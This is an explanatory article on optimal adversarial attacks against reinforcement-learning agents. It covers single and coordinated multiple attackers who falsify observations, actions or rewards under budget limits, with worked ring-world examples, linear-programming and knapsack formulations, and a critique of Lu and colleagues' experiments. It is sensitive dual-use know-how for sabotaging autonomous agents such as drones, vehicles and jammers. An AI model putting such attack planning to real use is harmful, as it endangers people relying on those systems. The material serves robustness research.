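# Optimal attacks by several coordinated attackers on multi-agent decision processes

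## What is an optimal attack on a decision process, and what does a single attacker do?

An adversarial attack on a sequential decision process deliberately interferes with an agent that acts step by step, such as a robot, a delivery drone or a program that steers a car. The attacker corrupts what the agent sees, does or earns, which reduces the agent's reward. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on neural-network agents in 2017. An *optimal* attack lowers the agent's expected total reward as far as the attacker's means allow. Researchers can calculate it exactly for small models.

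Most of this work is about a single attacker. A swarm of drones or a group of radio jammers differs because each member has its own battery and reaches some targets more easily than others. The easiest way to judge how much harm such a group can do is to compare it with a single attacker, whose problem researchers understand well.

### Decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then moves randomly to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and collects a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there until the end.

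Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems*, tested attacks on a process small enough to work through by hand. The process is a ring of three places, 0, 1 and 2, on which an agent can go left, go right or stay. Going left leads from 2 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 2. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and the opposite way with probability 0.2. An agent that tries to stay succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each neighbour with probability 0.1.

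The reward depends on where the agent was and where it lands. The reward for staying put is 11.6 at place 2, 3.0 at place 0, and 1.0 at place 1. Moving between places 0 and 1 gives 10.6 in one direction and 10.0 in the other. Moving between 0 and 2 gives 1.0, and moving between 1 and 2 gives nothing. A sensible agent therefore stays at place 2 if it is there, and otherwise moves back and forth between places 0 and 1.

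Backward induction, also called dynamic programming, finds the best policy by starting at the last step and working back to the first. In the last step only the immediate reward counts. An agent at place 2 that stays expects 0.8×11.6 + 0.1×1.0 + 0.1×0 = 9.38, while going right has an expected reward of 0.8 and going left 0.2, so it stays. The same calculation for places 0 and 1 gives values between 8 and 9, with an average of 8.34. One step earlier, an agent at place 2 that stays expects 9.38 immediately plus the value of the place where it lands, which gives 9.38 + 0.8×9.38 + 0.2×8.34, or about 18.55. Each step takes one pass through the table of states, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

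With several agents the model becomes a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) gives the usual definition: all agents act at once, and their joint action determines both the next state and each agent's reward. Their interests may coincide or conflict. In the ring experiments, two agents are under attack, each seeking its own reward, and the state is the pair of places they occupy, which gives nine states. Ten agents would give 59,049. Backward calculation still works in principle as agents are added, but the table soon becomes unmanageable.

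### What an attacker can change

A victim is an agent under attack, and a perturbation is any change the attacker makes to what a victim observes or does. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into the moments when information passes between the victim and the environment, and identifies four ways to attack. The attacker can move the environment into another state, falsify the victim's observation, replace the victim's action, or alter the reward before it reaches the victim.

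Observation attacks have received the most theoretical attention. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is wrong, the car may drive into a wall, even though nobody has tampered with the car or the road. The victim acts on a delusional state, the state it believes it is in, rather than its true state. Lu and his co-authors therefore divide each step of the ring game into two halves. In the first, the attackers create the delusion. In the second, the victim takes the action that suits the delusional state, but its movement and reward depend on its true state.

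The damage can depend a good deal on whether the attacker alters the victim's observations, its actions or the true state. McMahan and colleagues tested a victim that had 20 steps to cross a 10×10 grid. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered a lava cell. Without an attack, it scored 3. The attacker could interfere only in two corners of the grid. The optimal attack on observations lowered the score to −100, and optimal attacks on actions lowered it to −160. Attacks on the true state did the least damage, lowering the score only to 0, because a victim dropped into lava walks straight out again. The ranking might well differ on another layout.

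Changing rewards has little effect on the behaviour of a victim that has finished training, because its policy responds to observations, not rewards. Reward attacks matter more during training, when the victim learns from rewards. Liu and Lai study attacks during training by a single attacker who sits between the learning agents and their environment and can change both actions and rewards. They show that in some games even an attacker with full information cannot attack efficiently by changing only actions or only rewards. By changing both, an attacker can push a broad class of learning agents towards a policy of its choice, and the total amount of change needed grows more slowly than the length of training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, classifies attacks by what the attacker changes, whether training is over, and whether the attacker knows the victim's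 inner workings ("white box") or not ("black box").

The exact results on several attackers concern finished policies and false observations.

### Size, number and cost

If an attacker may show a victim anything at any time, the problem can become trivial. Every theory therefore limits the attacker, and the different kinds of limit are easy to confuse.

A size limit restricts how far a perturbed state may be from the true one. Zhang and colleagues write this limit as a set B(s), which contains the false states an attacker may present when the true state is s. These are often the neighbours of s, or all readings within some distance ε of it. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such a limit a magnitude constraint and contrasts it with a volume constraint, which caps how much data the attacker may alter.

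For attacks on a finished policy, the volume is usually the number of steps attacked. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) allows at most Γ attacks in an episode of L steps, with Γ much smaller than L, so the attacker must choose when to attack. Size and volume can also be limited together. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which attacks driving policies, caps both the size of each perturbation and the number per episode. With several victims, the number of victims also matters. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) derive an upper bound on the extra safety violations an attack can cause. The bound grows in proportion to ε but with the square of the number of compromised agents. They take this as a sign that reaching more agents may do more damage than deceiving each one more severely. Because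 this is only an upper bound, actual damage may grow more slowly.

A budget is the most flexible limit, because it can count some attacks more heavily than others. Liu and Lai count one unit for each changed action and, for each changed reward, the size of the change. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker tries to make an agent mistake one environment for another. Each of two possible confusions has its own weight, and the average weight must stay within a budget. In the worked example, the harm rose with the budget until the budget reached 0.711, and then stopped rising.

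Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* that a jammer with constant transmitting power uses energy in proportion to the number of time slots it blocks. Counting the blocked slots is then equivalent to measuring the energy used. This no longer holds when some targets take more power to reach than others.

The more important difference between limits is whether attacking now leaves less for later steps. A cap on the size of each attack does not have this effect, because it applies separately at every step, but a cap on the total number or total cost of attacks does. *Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020) has a case in between, a jammer that may attack in only a fixed fraction of the time slots in each period and then has to wait for the next period.

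### The single attacker's own decision process

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker knows, or can find out, how the victim will respond to any false observation. For example, the victim goes left when told that it is at place 1. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment, like the chance of slipping on the ring. The attacker's problem is then a Markov decision process in which only the attacker makes choices. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the attacker's state as the true state, its action as the false observation, and its reward as the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

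Backward calculation therefore works for the attacker too. Write Wₜ(s) for the lowest expected total reward to which the attacker can hold a victim from step t to the end, when the victim's true state is s. Then

Wₜ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, πₜ(ŝ)) · [R(s, s′) + Wₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here ŝ is the delusional state, and πₜ(ŝ) is the action the victim takes when it believes it is in ŝ. P is the probability that this action leads from the true state s to the new state s′, and R is the reward for that move. W is zero after the last step. The attacker tries each permitted ŝ and keeps the one that gives the smallest total.

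In the last step on the ring, a victim at place 2 that is not attacked chooses to stay and expects a reward of 9.38. An attacker with no limits can make it believe that it is at place 1 or place 0. If the victim believes it is at place 1, it goes left, because from there that would lead to the high-reward crossing to place 0. But going left from place 2 leads to place 1, which gives no reward, so the victim expects only 0.8×0 + 0.2×1.0 = 0.2. If it believes it is at place 0, it goes right and expects 0.8. The optimal attack is therefore to make it believe it is at place 1, and the damage, meaning the fall in expected total reward, is 9.18. Similar calculations give damage of just under 3 for a victim at place 0 and just under 2 for one at place 1, so an attack in the last step does the most harm at place 2.

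One step earlier, the attacker must also consider where the victim will go next. Deceiving the victim at place 2 now will probably move it to place 1, where the final deception hurts less. The best attack is still "place 1", because the reward of 11.6 is too large to let the victim collect. This attack limits the victim to about 2.2 over the two steps, instead of 18.55. Leaving the victim alone in the first step would let it earn about 10.

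McMahan and colleagues prove the general result for all four openings and any combination of them, under three conditions. The victim follows a fixed policy that depends on its current observation or on a finite memory, whose contents then become part of the attacker's state. The attacker can watch the interaction between victim and environment. What the attacker may do at any moment depends only on what has happened within the current step. Under these conditions, some optimal attack is deterministic. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute it in time polynomial in the size of both, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them. An attacker who lacks this knowledge can learn the attack by repeated trials against the same policy.

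A size limit meets the last of those conditions, but a budget for the whole episode does not, because how much the attacker has left depends on what it spent earlier. The usual fix is to include the remaining budget in the attacker's state, which makes the table larger. Having several victims adds no new difficulty in principle either, since, as McMahan and colleagues remark, many victims are to the attacker like one victim with a very large set of actions.

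Where the table is too large to fill in, the attacker can learn an approximate solution with the same algorithms that train the victims. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did this for simulated walking robots. Strong earlier attacks had brought the robots more or less to a halt, but the learned attack made them walk the wrong way. The paper also solved a small grid exactly, against a victim with a perfect table of values and no neural network. An attacker who could shift the victim's apparent position by a single cell repeatedly drove it into a trap. Better image recognition would not have removed this weakness, because the victim's policy was optimal only as long as its observations were true.

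All of this holds only if the victim's policy is fixed. If the victim can choose its policy with the attacker in mind, the two are playing a game. McMahan and colleagues show that even a near-optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient general method is known.

### The omniscient attacker

The solitary attacker of these results has unusual advantages. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, describe the customary figure as an all-knowing coordinator who pays the same to attack any victim. A common word for such an attacker is "omniscient", although knowledge is only part of what it has:

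1. One decision-maker chooses every perturbation.
2. It has full information about the true state and about every victim's policy.
3. All attacks draw on one budget, if there is any budget.
4. Every victim costs the same to attack.
5. It may attack any victim at any step.

Some papers assume only part of this list. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker see the global state and know the victims' algorithms, but they pick the compromised agents at random so that a clever selection cannot inflate the results.

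Drones, vehicles and jammers are likely to fall short on most of these points. A drone cannot transfer its battery charge to another in mid-flight, so each drone in a group has its own budget. Radio signals weaken with distance, so jamming a nearby receiver takes less power than jamming a distant one. In one of their 2023 simulations, Lu and his co-authors let the attack cost rise with the cube of the distance. They also consider attackers that harvest energy as they go and store it in a battery of limited capacity. A vehicle on one road may be unable to reach a victim on another, and it sees only the traffic around it.

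It is less clear how much missing information would weaken an attack. Haroon and colleagues trained a jammer against the controller of a simulated quadrotor, then gave the jammer either very noisy readings or only the craft's position. It still caused a crash in every episode. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attack that, in several tasks, matched or outperformed attacks that rely on imitating the victims, while using less information. These results suggest that an attacker can succeed with little information. But the quadrotor faced only one attacker, and noisy readings are a milder handicap than having the relevant information split among several attackers who cannot share it.

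The five assumptions also affect the mathematics differently. Separate budgets, unequal costs and unreachable victims all shrink the set of available attacks. If the attackers share what they know and follow one plan, they still act in effect as a single decision-maker, and backward calculation still finds the group's best attack. Once each attacker has to act on its own observations, no attacker knows the full state that the optimal rule depends on, so the problem no longer reduces to an ordinary decision process.

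## How should several attackers divide their budgets among victims within one step?

Attackers that share their information and follow one plan must still decide who attacks which victim and how much of their budget each uses on it. The best division is not obvious when attacking the same victim requires a small budget from one attacker and a large one from another. The 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues solves this problem exactly for small systems.

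### The model

There are m attackers and n victims. Attacker j has a budget bⱼ that it cannot transfer to another attacker. The pair cost C(i,j) measures how hard it is for attacker j to deceive victim i. This section covers per-step budgets, which refill at every step and do not carry over. (The paper also treats all-time budgets, which attackers can save.) The attackers know the victims' policies, and the victims do not know that anyone is attacking them. The attackers want to minimise the victims' total reward, regardless of which victim loses it.

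Each step has the same two halves as in the ring game: the attackers deceive the victims, and then the victims move. With S places and n victims, there are Sⁿ possible combinations of beliefs, so there are nine for two victims on the ring.

Write xᵢⱼ for the amount that attacker j spends on victim i. For every true state s of the whole system, the attackers solve this problem:

minimise Σₖ P(σₖ | x, s) · V(σₖ)

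subject to

- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every attacker j
- xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair
- 0 ≤ P(σₖ | x, s) ≤ 1 for every k

Here σₖ is the k-th combination of beliefs, together with the true places, and P is the probability that the spending x produces σₖ. V(σₖ) is the total reward the victims can expect from the current step onward if the attackers attack optimally afterwards. Backward calculation gives V, as it does for a single attacker. For two victims on the ring and five steps, there are 45 such problems to solve, one for each of the nine joint states at each step.

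Because the budgets refill, the future enters the problem only through V.

### Proportional effort

The problem above does not specify how spending turns into deception. Lu and his co-authors use a rule they call "proportional effort success". The probability of fooling victim i is

pᵢ = min( Σⱼ xᵢⱼ / C(i,j), 1 )

An attacker that spends half its pair cost on a victim fools that victim half the time. Two attackers that each spend half their own pair cost on the same victim fool it every time, so any further spending on that victim is wasted.

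The formula in the 2023 paper has "max" where the one here has "min". Taken literally, "max" would make the probability at least 1 even if no attacker spent anything. It must be a misprint, because according to the paper's next sentence, the probability grows with the sum until the sum reaches 1. The 2024 camouflage paper by Lu and colleagues repeats the "max" in a matching formula for attackers who disguise themselves. A longer manuscript on the same subject by Lu, Liu and colleagues, *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, has "min".

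Under this rule the attackers control how likely a victim is to be wrong, but they cannot choose what it wrongly believes. A fooled victim is equally likely to believe it is at any of the other places. On the ring with the 2024 rewards, this randomness reduces the damage at place 2 only slightly. A single attacker who could choose the delusion did damage of 9.18 there in the last step. With a random delusion the victim expects 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8, so the damage is 8.88.

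### The last step

Let dᵢ be the damage from fooling victim i in the last step, averaged over the false places it might believe in. Each victim moves and earns separately, and no later steps follow, so the expected total damage is simply the sum of pᵢdᵢ over all the victims. Substituting the proportional effort rule gives

total damage = Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ / C(i,j)) · xᵢⱼ

as long as no victim receives more effort than it takes to fool it for certain. This expression is linear in the spending, and so are the constraints: each attacker stays within its budget, and the effort on each victim adds up to at most 1. The attackers therefore face a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

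With one attacker, the solution is a ranking, which George Dantzig described in 1957. The attacker divides the damage from fooling each victim by the budget needed to fool it, and starts with the victim that has the highest ratio. It spends on that victim until the victim is certain to be fooled, then moves to the next, and continues until the budget runs out.

Several attackers who each follow this ranking independently can do badly. Suppose that fooling victim 1 does damage 10 and fooling victim 2 does damage 6. Attacker A has a budget of 1.5 units and needs 1 unit to fool victim 1, but 2 units to fool victim 2. Attacker B has a budget of 0.5 units and needs 1 unit to fool either victim. Victim 1 is the better target for both attackers. If both use their whole budgets on it, they use twice what is needed to fool it and leave victim 2 alone.

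| A spends | B spends | Chance of fooling victim 1 | Chance of fooling victim 2 | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 on victim 1 | 0.5 on victim 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 on victim 1, 0.5 on victim 2 | 0.5 on victim 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 on victim 1, 1 on victim 2 | 0.5 on victim 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 on victim 1, 0.5 on victim 2 | 0.5 on victim 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 14.5 |

In the second row, A stops spending on victim 1 once its own contribution is enough, but B's half unit is still wasted. The third row wastes nothing but still falls short of the fourth, because the wrong attacker is helping with victim 1. Attacking victim 1 takes the same amount of budget from either attacker, but half a unit of B's budget would do damage of 3 on victim 2, and half a unit of A's only 1.5. The choice of attacker therefore depends on how much damage each gives up elsewhere, which economists call comparative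 advantage.

No plan can do more than 14.5 damage. We can check this by assigning a value of 3 to each unit of A's budget, 6 to each unit of B's, and 7 to the full deception of victim 1. A unit of A's budget does 10 damage if spent on victim 1, which equals 3 + 7, and 3 damage if spent on victim 2. A unit of B's budget does 10 damage if spent on victim 1, which is less than 6 + 7, and 6 damage if spent on victim 2. A plan's damage therefore can't exceed the total value of what it uses, which is at most 1.5×3 + 0.5×6 + 7 = 14.5.

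These values also measure how much extra damage a small budget increase would do. A small increase in B's budget adds twice as much damage as the same increase in A's, so the pair could do more damage if A could transfer some of its budget to B, but separate budgets rule this out.

The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of attackers and victims. Each victim that the attackers are certain to fool under the plan gets a discount, which is 7 for victim 1 in the example, and every other victim's discount is zero. Each attacker spends its budget where damage minus discount, per unit of its own cost, is highest. For B this is 3 on victim 1 and 6 on victim 2, so B attacks victim 2. For A it is 3 on both, so A may split its budget.

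A coordinator could therefore run most of the attack by announcing one number for each victim, but it would still have to settle the ties. The damage would be 13 if A put its whole budget on victim 1, but only 6 if A put it all on victim 2, because nobody would then be attacking victim 1. A linear programme of this form also always has an optimal solution that uses at most m + n of the m × n possible pairs. With ten attackers and ten victims, that is at most 20 of the 100 pairs, so most attackers in such a plan deal with one or two victims.

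### Earlier steps

One step earlier, the victims' next position also matters. If budgets are scarce, its value can't be found by adding up a separate value for each victim, because an attacker that uses its budget on one victim at the next step has less left for another.

Take two victims, fooled independently of each other with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Write F₀₀ for the total reward they can expect if the attackers fool neither, F₁₀ if they fool only victim 1, F₀₁ if only victim 2, and F₁₁ if both. The expected total is

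F₀₀ − p₁(F₀₀ − F₁₀) − p₂(F₀₀ − F₀₁) + p₁p₂(F₀₀ − F₁₀ − F₀₁ + F₁₁)

In the last step, the final bracket is zero because the damage from fooling both victims equals the sum of the damages from fooling each alone. In earlier steps, it is usually nonzero. Suppose a deception tends to send its victim to a place where the attackers have enough budget to fool only one victim at a time. Sending both victims there is then worth less than twice as much as sending one, so the bracket is positive. The bracket can also be negative, for instance if fooling only one victim would bring the two together in a place where attacks require a large budget.

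The p₁p₂ term can make it better to split the budget or to concentrate it on one victim, depending on the sign of the bracket. Suppose a single attacker has a budget of 1, a cost of 1 for each victim, and damage of 5 from fooling either victim alone. If the bracket is −4, an even split does 6 damage, while spending everything on one victim does 5. If the bracket is +4, the even split does only 4, so the attacker should concentrate on one victim. Now suppose the bracket is still +4 but fooling victim 2 alone does only 4.5 damage. Spending everything on victim 1 is then best, but an attacker that starts with everything on victim 2 and improves its plan by small changes will stay there, because every small change reduces the damage.

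*On the convexification of a bilinearly constrained set with a common variable* (2026) notes that problems with products of variables are generally non-convex. A common remedy replaces each product with linear bounds. For the sets studied there, the standard bounds are exact with one product but need not be when several products share a variable. This happens with three victims, where p₁ is multiplied by p₂ in one product and by p₃ in another. With n victims, the attackers have to weigh 2ⁿ combinations of fooled and unfooled victims, and products of up to n probabilities appear.

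Lu and colleagues do not discuss how to solve this harder form of the problem, but their method is optimal only if the solver finds the true minimum at every step. With two victims, a fine search over two probabilities is enough. The products also disappear if the budgets are so large that they never limit the attackers, who can then handle each victim separately.

### All-or-nothing attacks

An attack may have no effect if it gets only part of the budget it needs. A jammer that is too weak to break a radio link may leave it working perfectly, and a forged signal may do nothing until the receiver locks on to it. Lu and colleagues use yes-or-no attacks in their version with all-time budgets. An attacker either spends the full amount needed to take part in attacking a victim or stays out.

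In the example with A and B, this removes most of the benefit of planning. A has enough budget to fool victim 1, but B doesn't have enough to fool anyone, so the damage is 10, all of it from A. Letting the two combine their efforts would not help, since after fooling victim 1 they could supply at most three quarters of the effort needed for victim 2.

It also makes the problem harder to solve, even with one attacker and one step. The attacker must choose the set of victims that gives the most total damage without exceeding the budget. This is the knapsack problem, where each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most value into a bag that can carry only so much weight. Ranking victims by damage per unit of cost no longer always works. Suppose the budget is 10, one victim costs 6 to attack for damage of 10, and two others cost 5 each for damage of 7 each. The first has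 the best ratio, but attacking it leaves only 4, which is too little to attack either of the others. Attacking the other two does damage of 14.

Any knapsack problem can be written as such an attack, so the attack problem is at least as hard. Richard Karp proved that the knapsack problem is NP-hard, as Dughmi, Kalayci and Liu (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Sparsifiers for Stochastic Knapsack and Assignment Problems*. For a single attacker this is a minor obstacle, because fast methods can approximate the optimum as closely as desired.

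If each attacker has a separate budget, costs depend on both the attacker and the victim, and one attacker is enough to fool a victim, then dividing the budgets is a generalised assignment problem. The attackers are the bags, the victims are the items, and an item's weight depends on the bag it goes into. Dughmi and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 10/11 of the greatest possible damage. The best known guarantee is only slightly above 63%.

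This difficulty comes more from the pair costs than from the separate budgets. If the budgets are separate but each victim's cost is the same for every attacker, efficient methods can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum, although the time they need rises more steeply with the precision. *Approximating Geometric Knapsack via L-packings* (2017) notes that the problem stays hard to approximate even when all budgets are equal, all victims are worth the same, and each pair cost is either 1 or a tiny amount more than 1.

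Such results concern the worst cases among large problems. For a fixed number of attackers, the 2017 paper gives a method that gets as close to the optimum as desired. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for Two Dimensional Guillotine Strip Packing* (2022) also describes an exact method for whole-number costs and budgets. It goes through the victims one at a time and records the best result for every possible combination of remaining budgets. The work grows with the number of victims times the product of all the budgets. Twenty victims and two attackers with budgets of 10 need a table of about 2,000 entries, while ten such attackers would need 200 billion. A small group of drones could therefore plan an all-or-nothing attack exactly, but a large swarm would probably need a good approximation.

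### Does effort really add up?

The proportional effort rule makes the last step easy, but it favors groups of attackers. Under this rule, two attackers who would each succeed half the time alone always succeed together. This is plausible for jammers, whose power adds up at the receiver, but much less so for attackers who separately try to deceive the same victim, because both attempts may fail.

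Military planners who assign weapons to targets usually take the second view. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), each weapon fired at a target has its own chance of missing, and the target survives only if they all miss. The chances of missing multiply, so two shots that each hit half the time destroy the target in 75% of cases. Each further shot at the same target raises the chance of destroying it by less than the one before.

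Under this assumption, A's attempt to fool victim 2 in the best plan succeeds with probability 0.25 and B's with probability 0.5, so the chance of fooling victim 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and the damage falls from 14.5 to 13.75. The best plan stays the same only because A can still fool victim 1 for certain without help. In general, diminishing returns give attackers a reason to spread effort over more victims.

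In further tests with larger simulations of robot teams, Zhu and colleagues found some loosely related evidence. The victims' rewards changed little across the perturbation sizes they tried, while violations of the safety limits depended more visibly on how many agents they compromised, especially between one and three. Larger perturbations to the same agents seem to have gained the attacker little. But perturbation size is not the same as spending, and the tests covered only small changes in size, so they cannot settle which rule is right.

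### The experiment

Lu and colleagues tested their per-step method on the ring with two attackers, two victims and five steps. Attacker 1 stays at place 0 with a budget of 0.8 per step, and attacker 2 stays at place 2 with a budget of 0.5 per step. The pair cost is the cube of the distance between attacker and victim, plus 0.0001. For comparison, they ran a random attack, in which each attacker spends its whole budget on one victim. Attacker 1's victim is picked at random, and attacker 2 takes the other.

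Under the optimal attack, the victims kept 28% of the reward they would have earned without an attack. This was 52% of what they earned under the random attack, so the random attack left them about 54% of the unattacked reward. Planning thus increased their loss of reward from about 46% to 72%.

The gain is large, but the settings hardly test how attackers should divide scarce budgets, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. On a ring of three places, a victim is either at the same place as an attacker or one place away. If neighbouring places are one unit apart, the pair cost is therefore either 0.0001 or 1.0001. Attacker 1 can fool any victim at place 0 at a pair cost of only 0.0001, and attacker 2 can do the same at place 2. Only victims at place 1 have a pair cost of 1.0001 for both attackers.

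The attackers have a combined budget of 1.3 at each step. If one victim is at place 1 and the other is elsewhere, they can fool both for certain and have almost 0.3 left. If neither victim is at place 1, fooling both takes at most 0.0002. The budget limits them only when both victims are at place 1, which is one of the nine joint states. Fooling both for certain would take 2.0002, so the attackers can fool one for certain and the other about 30% of the time, or each about 65% of the time.

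How often this happens depends on how the victims move. With the policy from the 2024 ring, two victims fooled at every step would both be at place 1 about 12% of the time in the long run. The rest of the time, the "cost-constrained" attackers have practically all the budget they could use. The cubic cost is not tested either, because cubing 0 or 1 doesn't change it.

The random attack is also weak for reasons that have little to do with scarcity. It fools a victim at place 0 for certain if attacker 1 picks that victim and half the time if attacker 2 does, so the average probability is 0.75. The average is 0.9 at place 2 and 0.65 at place 1. When both victims are at place 1, the random attack therefore fools 1.3 victims on average, as many as the optimal attack can, so the two do equal damage in that state in the last step. The random attack does worse elsewhere because it sometimes sends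 an attacker after a distant victim when that attacker could have fooled a nearby one using almost none of its budget.

The attackers would avoid that mistake if each first spent its budget on any victim at its own place and then spent the rest on victims at place 1. This rule gives the highest possible number of deceptions in all nine states. The full optimisation can improve on it only by planning ahead, for example by leaving a victim alone when the victim would then move somewhere worse for itself, or by keeping the two victims from arriving at place 1 together.

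The 28% is hard to check directly because the 2023 paper does not give the rewards. They probably differed from those of the ring in the camouflage manuscript, where Lu and colleagues report that an attack on perception with no cost limit left the victims 33.1% of their reward. A limited attacker cannot do better than an unlimited one in the same game, so the two experiments must differ in their rewards or in some other part of the set-up.

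Smaller budgets would have made a better test. If the two attackers had less than 1 between them, the budgets would bind whenever at least one victim was at place 1, which is the case in five of the nine states. The camouflage manuscript includes a test with varying budgets, in which two attackers face three victims on a three-by-three board. The attackers pretend to be on other squares, and each disguise uses an amount of budget equal to the number of rows and columns between the real and the pretended position. Lu and his co-authors tried budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 per step. The victims' reward fell as the budget rose, and at 6 the attack did as much damage as one without limits. This is because the most distant disguises available from the attackers' two squares use 2 and 3, so a budget of 5 is already enough for any pair of disguises. A smaller budget can limit the attack, but the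 attackers in this test share one budget, so how they would fare with separate ones remains open.

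## How should attackers spread their budgets over time?

A drone with one battery charge for a whole mission has to decide when to attack as well as whom. The 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues contains a second algorithm, which handles such all-time budgets. Each attacker receives its budget at the start and may spend it at any step before the end.

### Keeping track of what is left

Lu and his co-authors handle budgets that carry over in the usual way, by adding each attacker's unspent budget to the planning state. The rest of that state consists of the victims' true and delusional states.

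A joint attack consists of a list of target delusions, which are the places where the attackers want each victim to believe it is, and a matrix β of zeros and ones, with a row for each victim and a column for each attacker. If attacker j takes part in attacking victim i, the entry βᵢⱼ is 1 and the attacker spends the full pair cost C(i,j). In the paper's experiment, attacker 1 spends 3 to attack victim 1 and 2 to attack victim 2, while attacker 2 spends 1 to attack either. If attacker 1 attacks victim 2 and attacker 2 attacks both victims, each attacker spends 2, so budgets of 10 each fall to 8.

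The algorithm works backward in half-steps. Write Vₜ(s, b) for the lowest total reward to which the attackers can hold the victims from step t onward, when the true states are s and the unspent budgets are b. In the second half of a step, the victims already hold their beliefs ŝ and act on them. The attackers have no choice left to make, so the algorithm only averages over the places where the victims may land:

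Uₜ(s, ŝ, b) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, πₜ(ŝ)) · [R(s, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b)]

In the first half, the attackers choose. For every attack they can afford, the algorithm deducts the cost from their budgets and weights each set of beliefs by the probability P′ that the attack produces it. It keeps the attack with the smallest total:

Vₜ(s, b) = min over (g, β) of Σ_ŝ P′(ŝ | s, g, β) · Uₜ(s, ŝ, b − c(β))

Here g is the list of target delusions, c(β) is the budget each attacker uses, and V is zero after the last step. The delusional states matter only between the two halves of a step, so the table for whole steps needs only s and b.

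*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) applies a similar idea to planning rather than attack. It looks for policies that hold up when a system can depart from its normal behaviour only a limited number of times. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to that field, turns this problem into a game whose state includes the number of departures so far. Once the adversary has used all its allowed departures, it must let the system run normally. Lu and colleagues replace this single count with a separate budget for each attacker, and each pair can have its own cost.

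### When saving pays

An attack now is worthwhile if it does more damage than the same budget could do later. On the ring, this can depend on where the victim is. Suppose a single attacker has the budget for one deception in the last two steps and can choose the delusion. With the 2024 rewards, a victim that starts at place 2 has an expected total reward of about 8.5 if the attacker deceives it immediately, and about 10 if the attacker waits, because the victim will probably collect the reward of 11.6 before the deception. For a victim that starts at place 0, the totals are about 12 and about 10, so the attacker should wait. If the attacker immediately told this victim that it was at place 1, for example, the victim would head towards place 2, where it could collect the largest reward undisturbed in the last step.

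Attacks at different steps can also reinforce one another. Haroon and colleagues contrast jamming at a fixed rate with earlier results in which the optimal schedule groups the attacks.

With several attackers, the value of one attacker's unspent budget depends on what the others have left. Suppose attackers A and B have one unit each. A can do damage of 4 now on its own. At the next step, with probability p, A and B can do damage of 10 together if each spends a unit. If A attacks now, the total damage is 4, and B's unit becomes worthless because B cannot use the later opportunity alone. If A waits, the expected damage is 10p, so waiting is better when p is above 0.4.

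A greedy attacker, which does as much damage as it can at each step, attacks now whatever p is. At p = 0.9 it does damage of 4, while a pair that waits does expected damage of 9. This shortfall can be arbitrarily large, since the later opportunity could be worth 1,000 instead of 10. The backward recursion avoids the mistake because its table has separate entries for the budgets (1, 1) and (0, 1), and only the entry for (1, 1) includes the expected damage of 10p.

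Small changes to the example change the best plan:

- If either attacker could exploit the later opportunity alone, A should attack now and leave the later attack to B. The expected damage is then 4 + 10p.
- If A's chance to do damage of 4 will still be there at the next step, A should wait however small p is, because it can fall back on the smaller attack.
- If the joint opportunity has a 10% chance of arising at each of several later steps, waiting is worthwhile with five steps left, when the chance that it arises at least once is 41%. With four steps left the chance is only 34%, and A should attack.

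So attackers should become less selective as the end approaches. If their budgets refilled at every step, A would attack both now and at the next step, and would not have to choose between them.

### The size of the table

In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, two attackers each have a budget of 10, spent in whole units. Each can have from 0 to 10 units left, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. The victims have nine joint positions on the ring, so the table has 9 × 121 = 1,089 entries at each time step. A pooled budget of 20 would need only 9 × 21 = 189 entries, since only the total left would matter, and per-step budgets would need nine.

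For each entry, the algorithm compares up to 144 joint attacks, because there are nine combinations of target delusions, each with 16 ways to fill a two-by-two matrix with zeros and ones. Over five steps, this comes to fewer than 800,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

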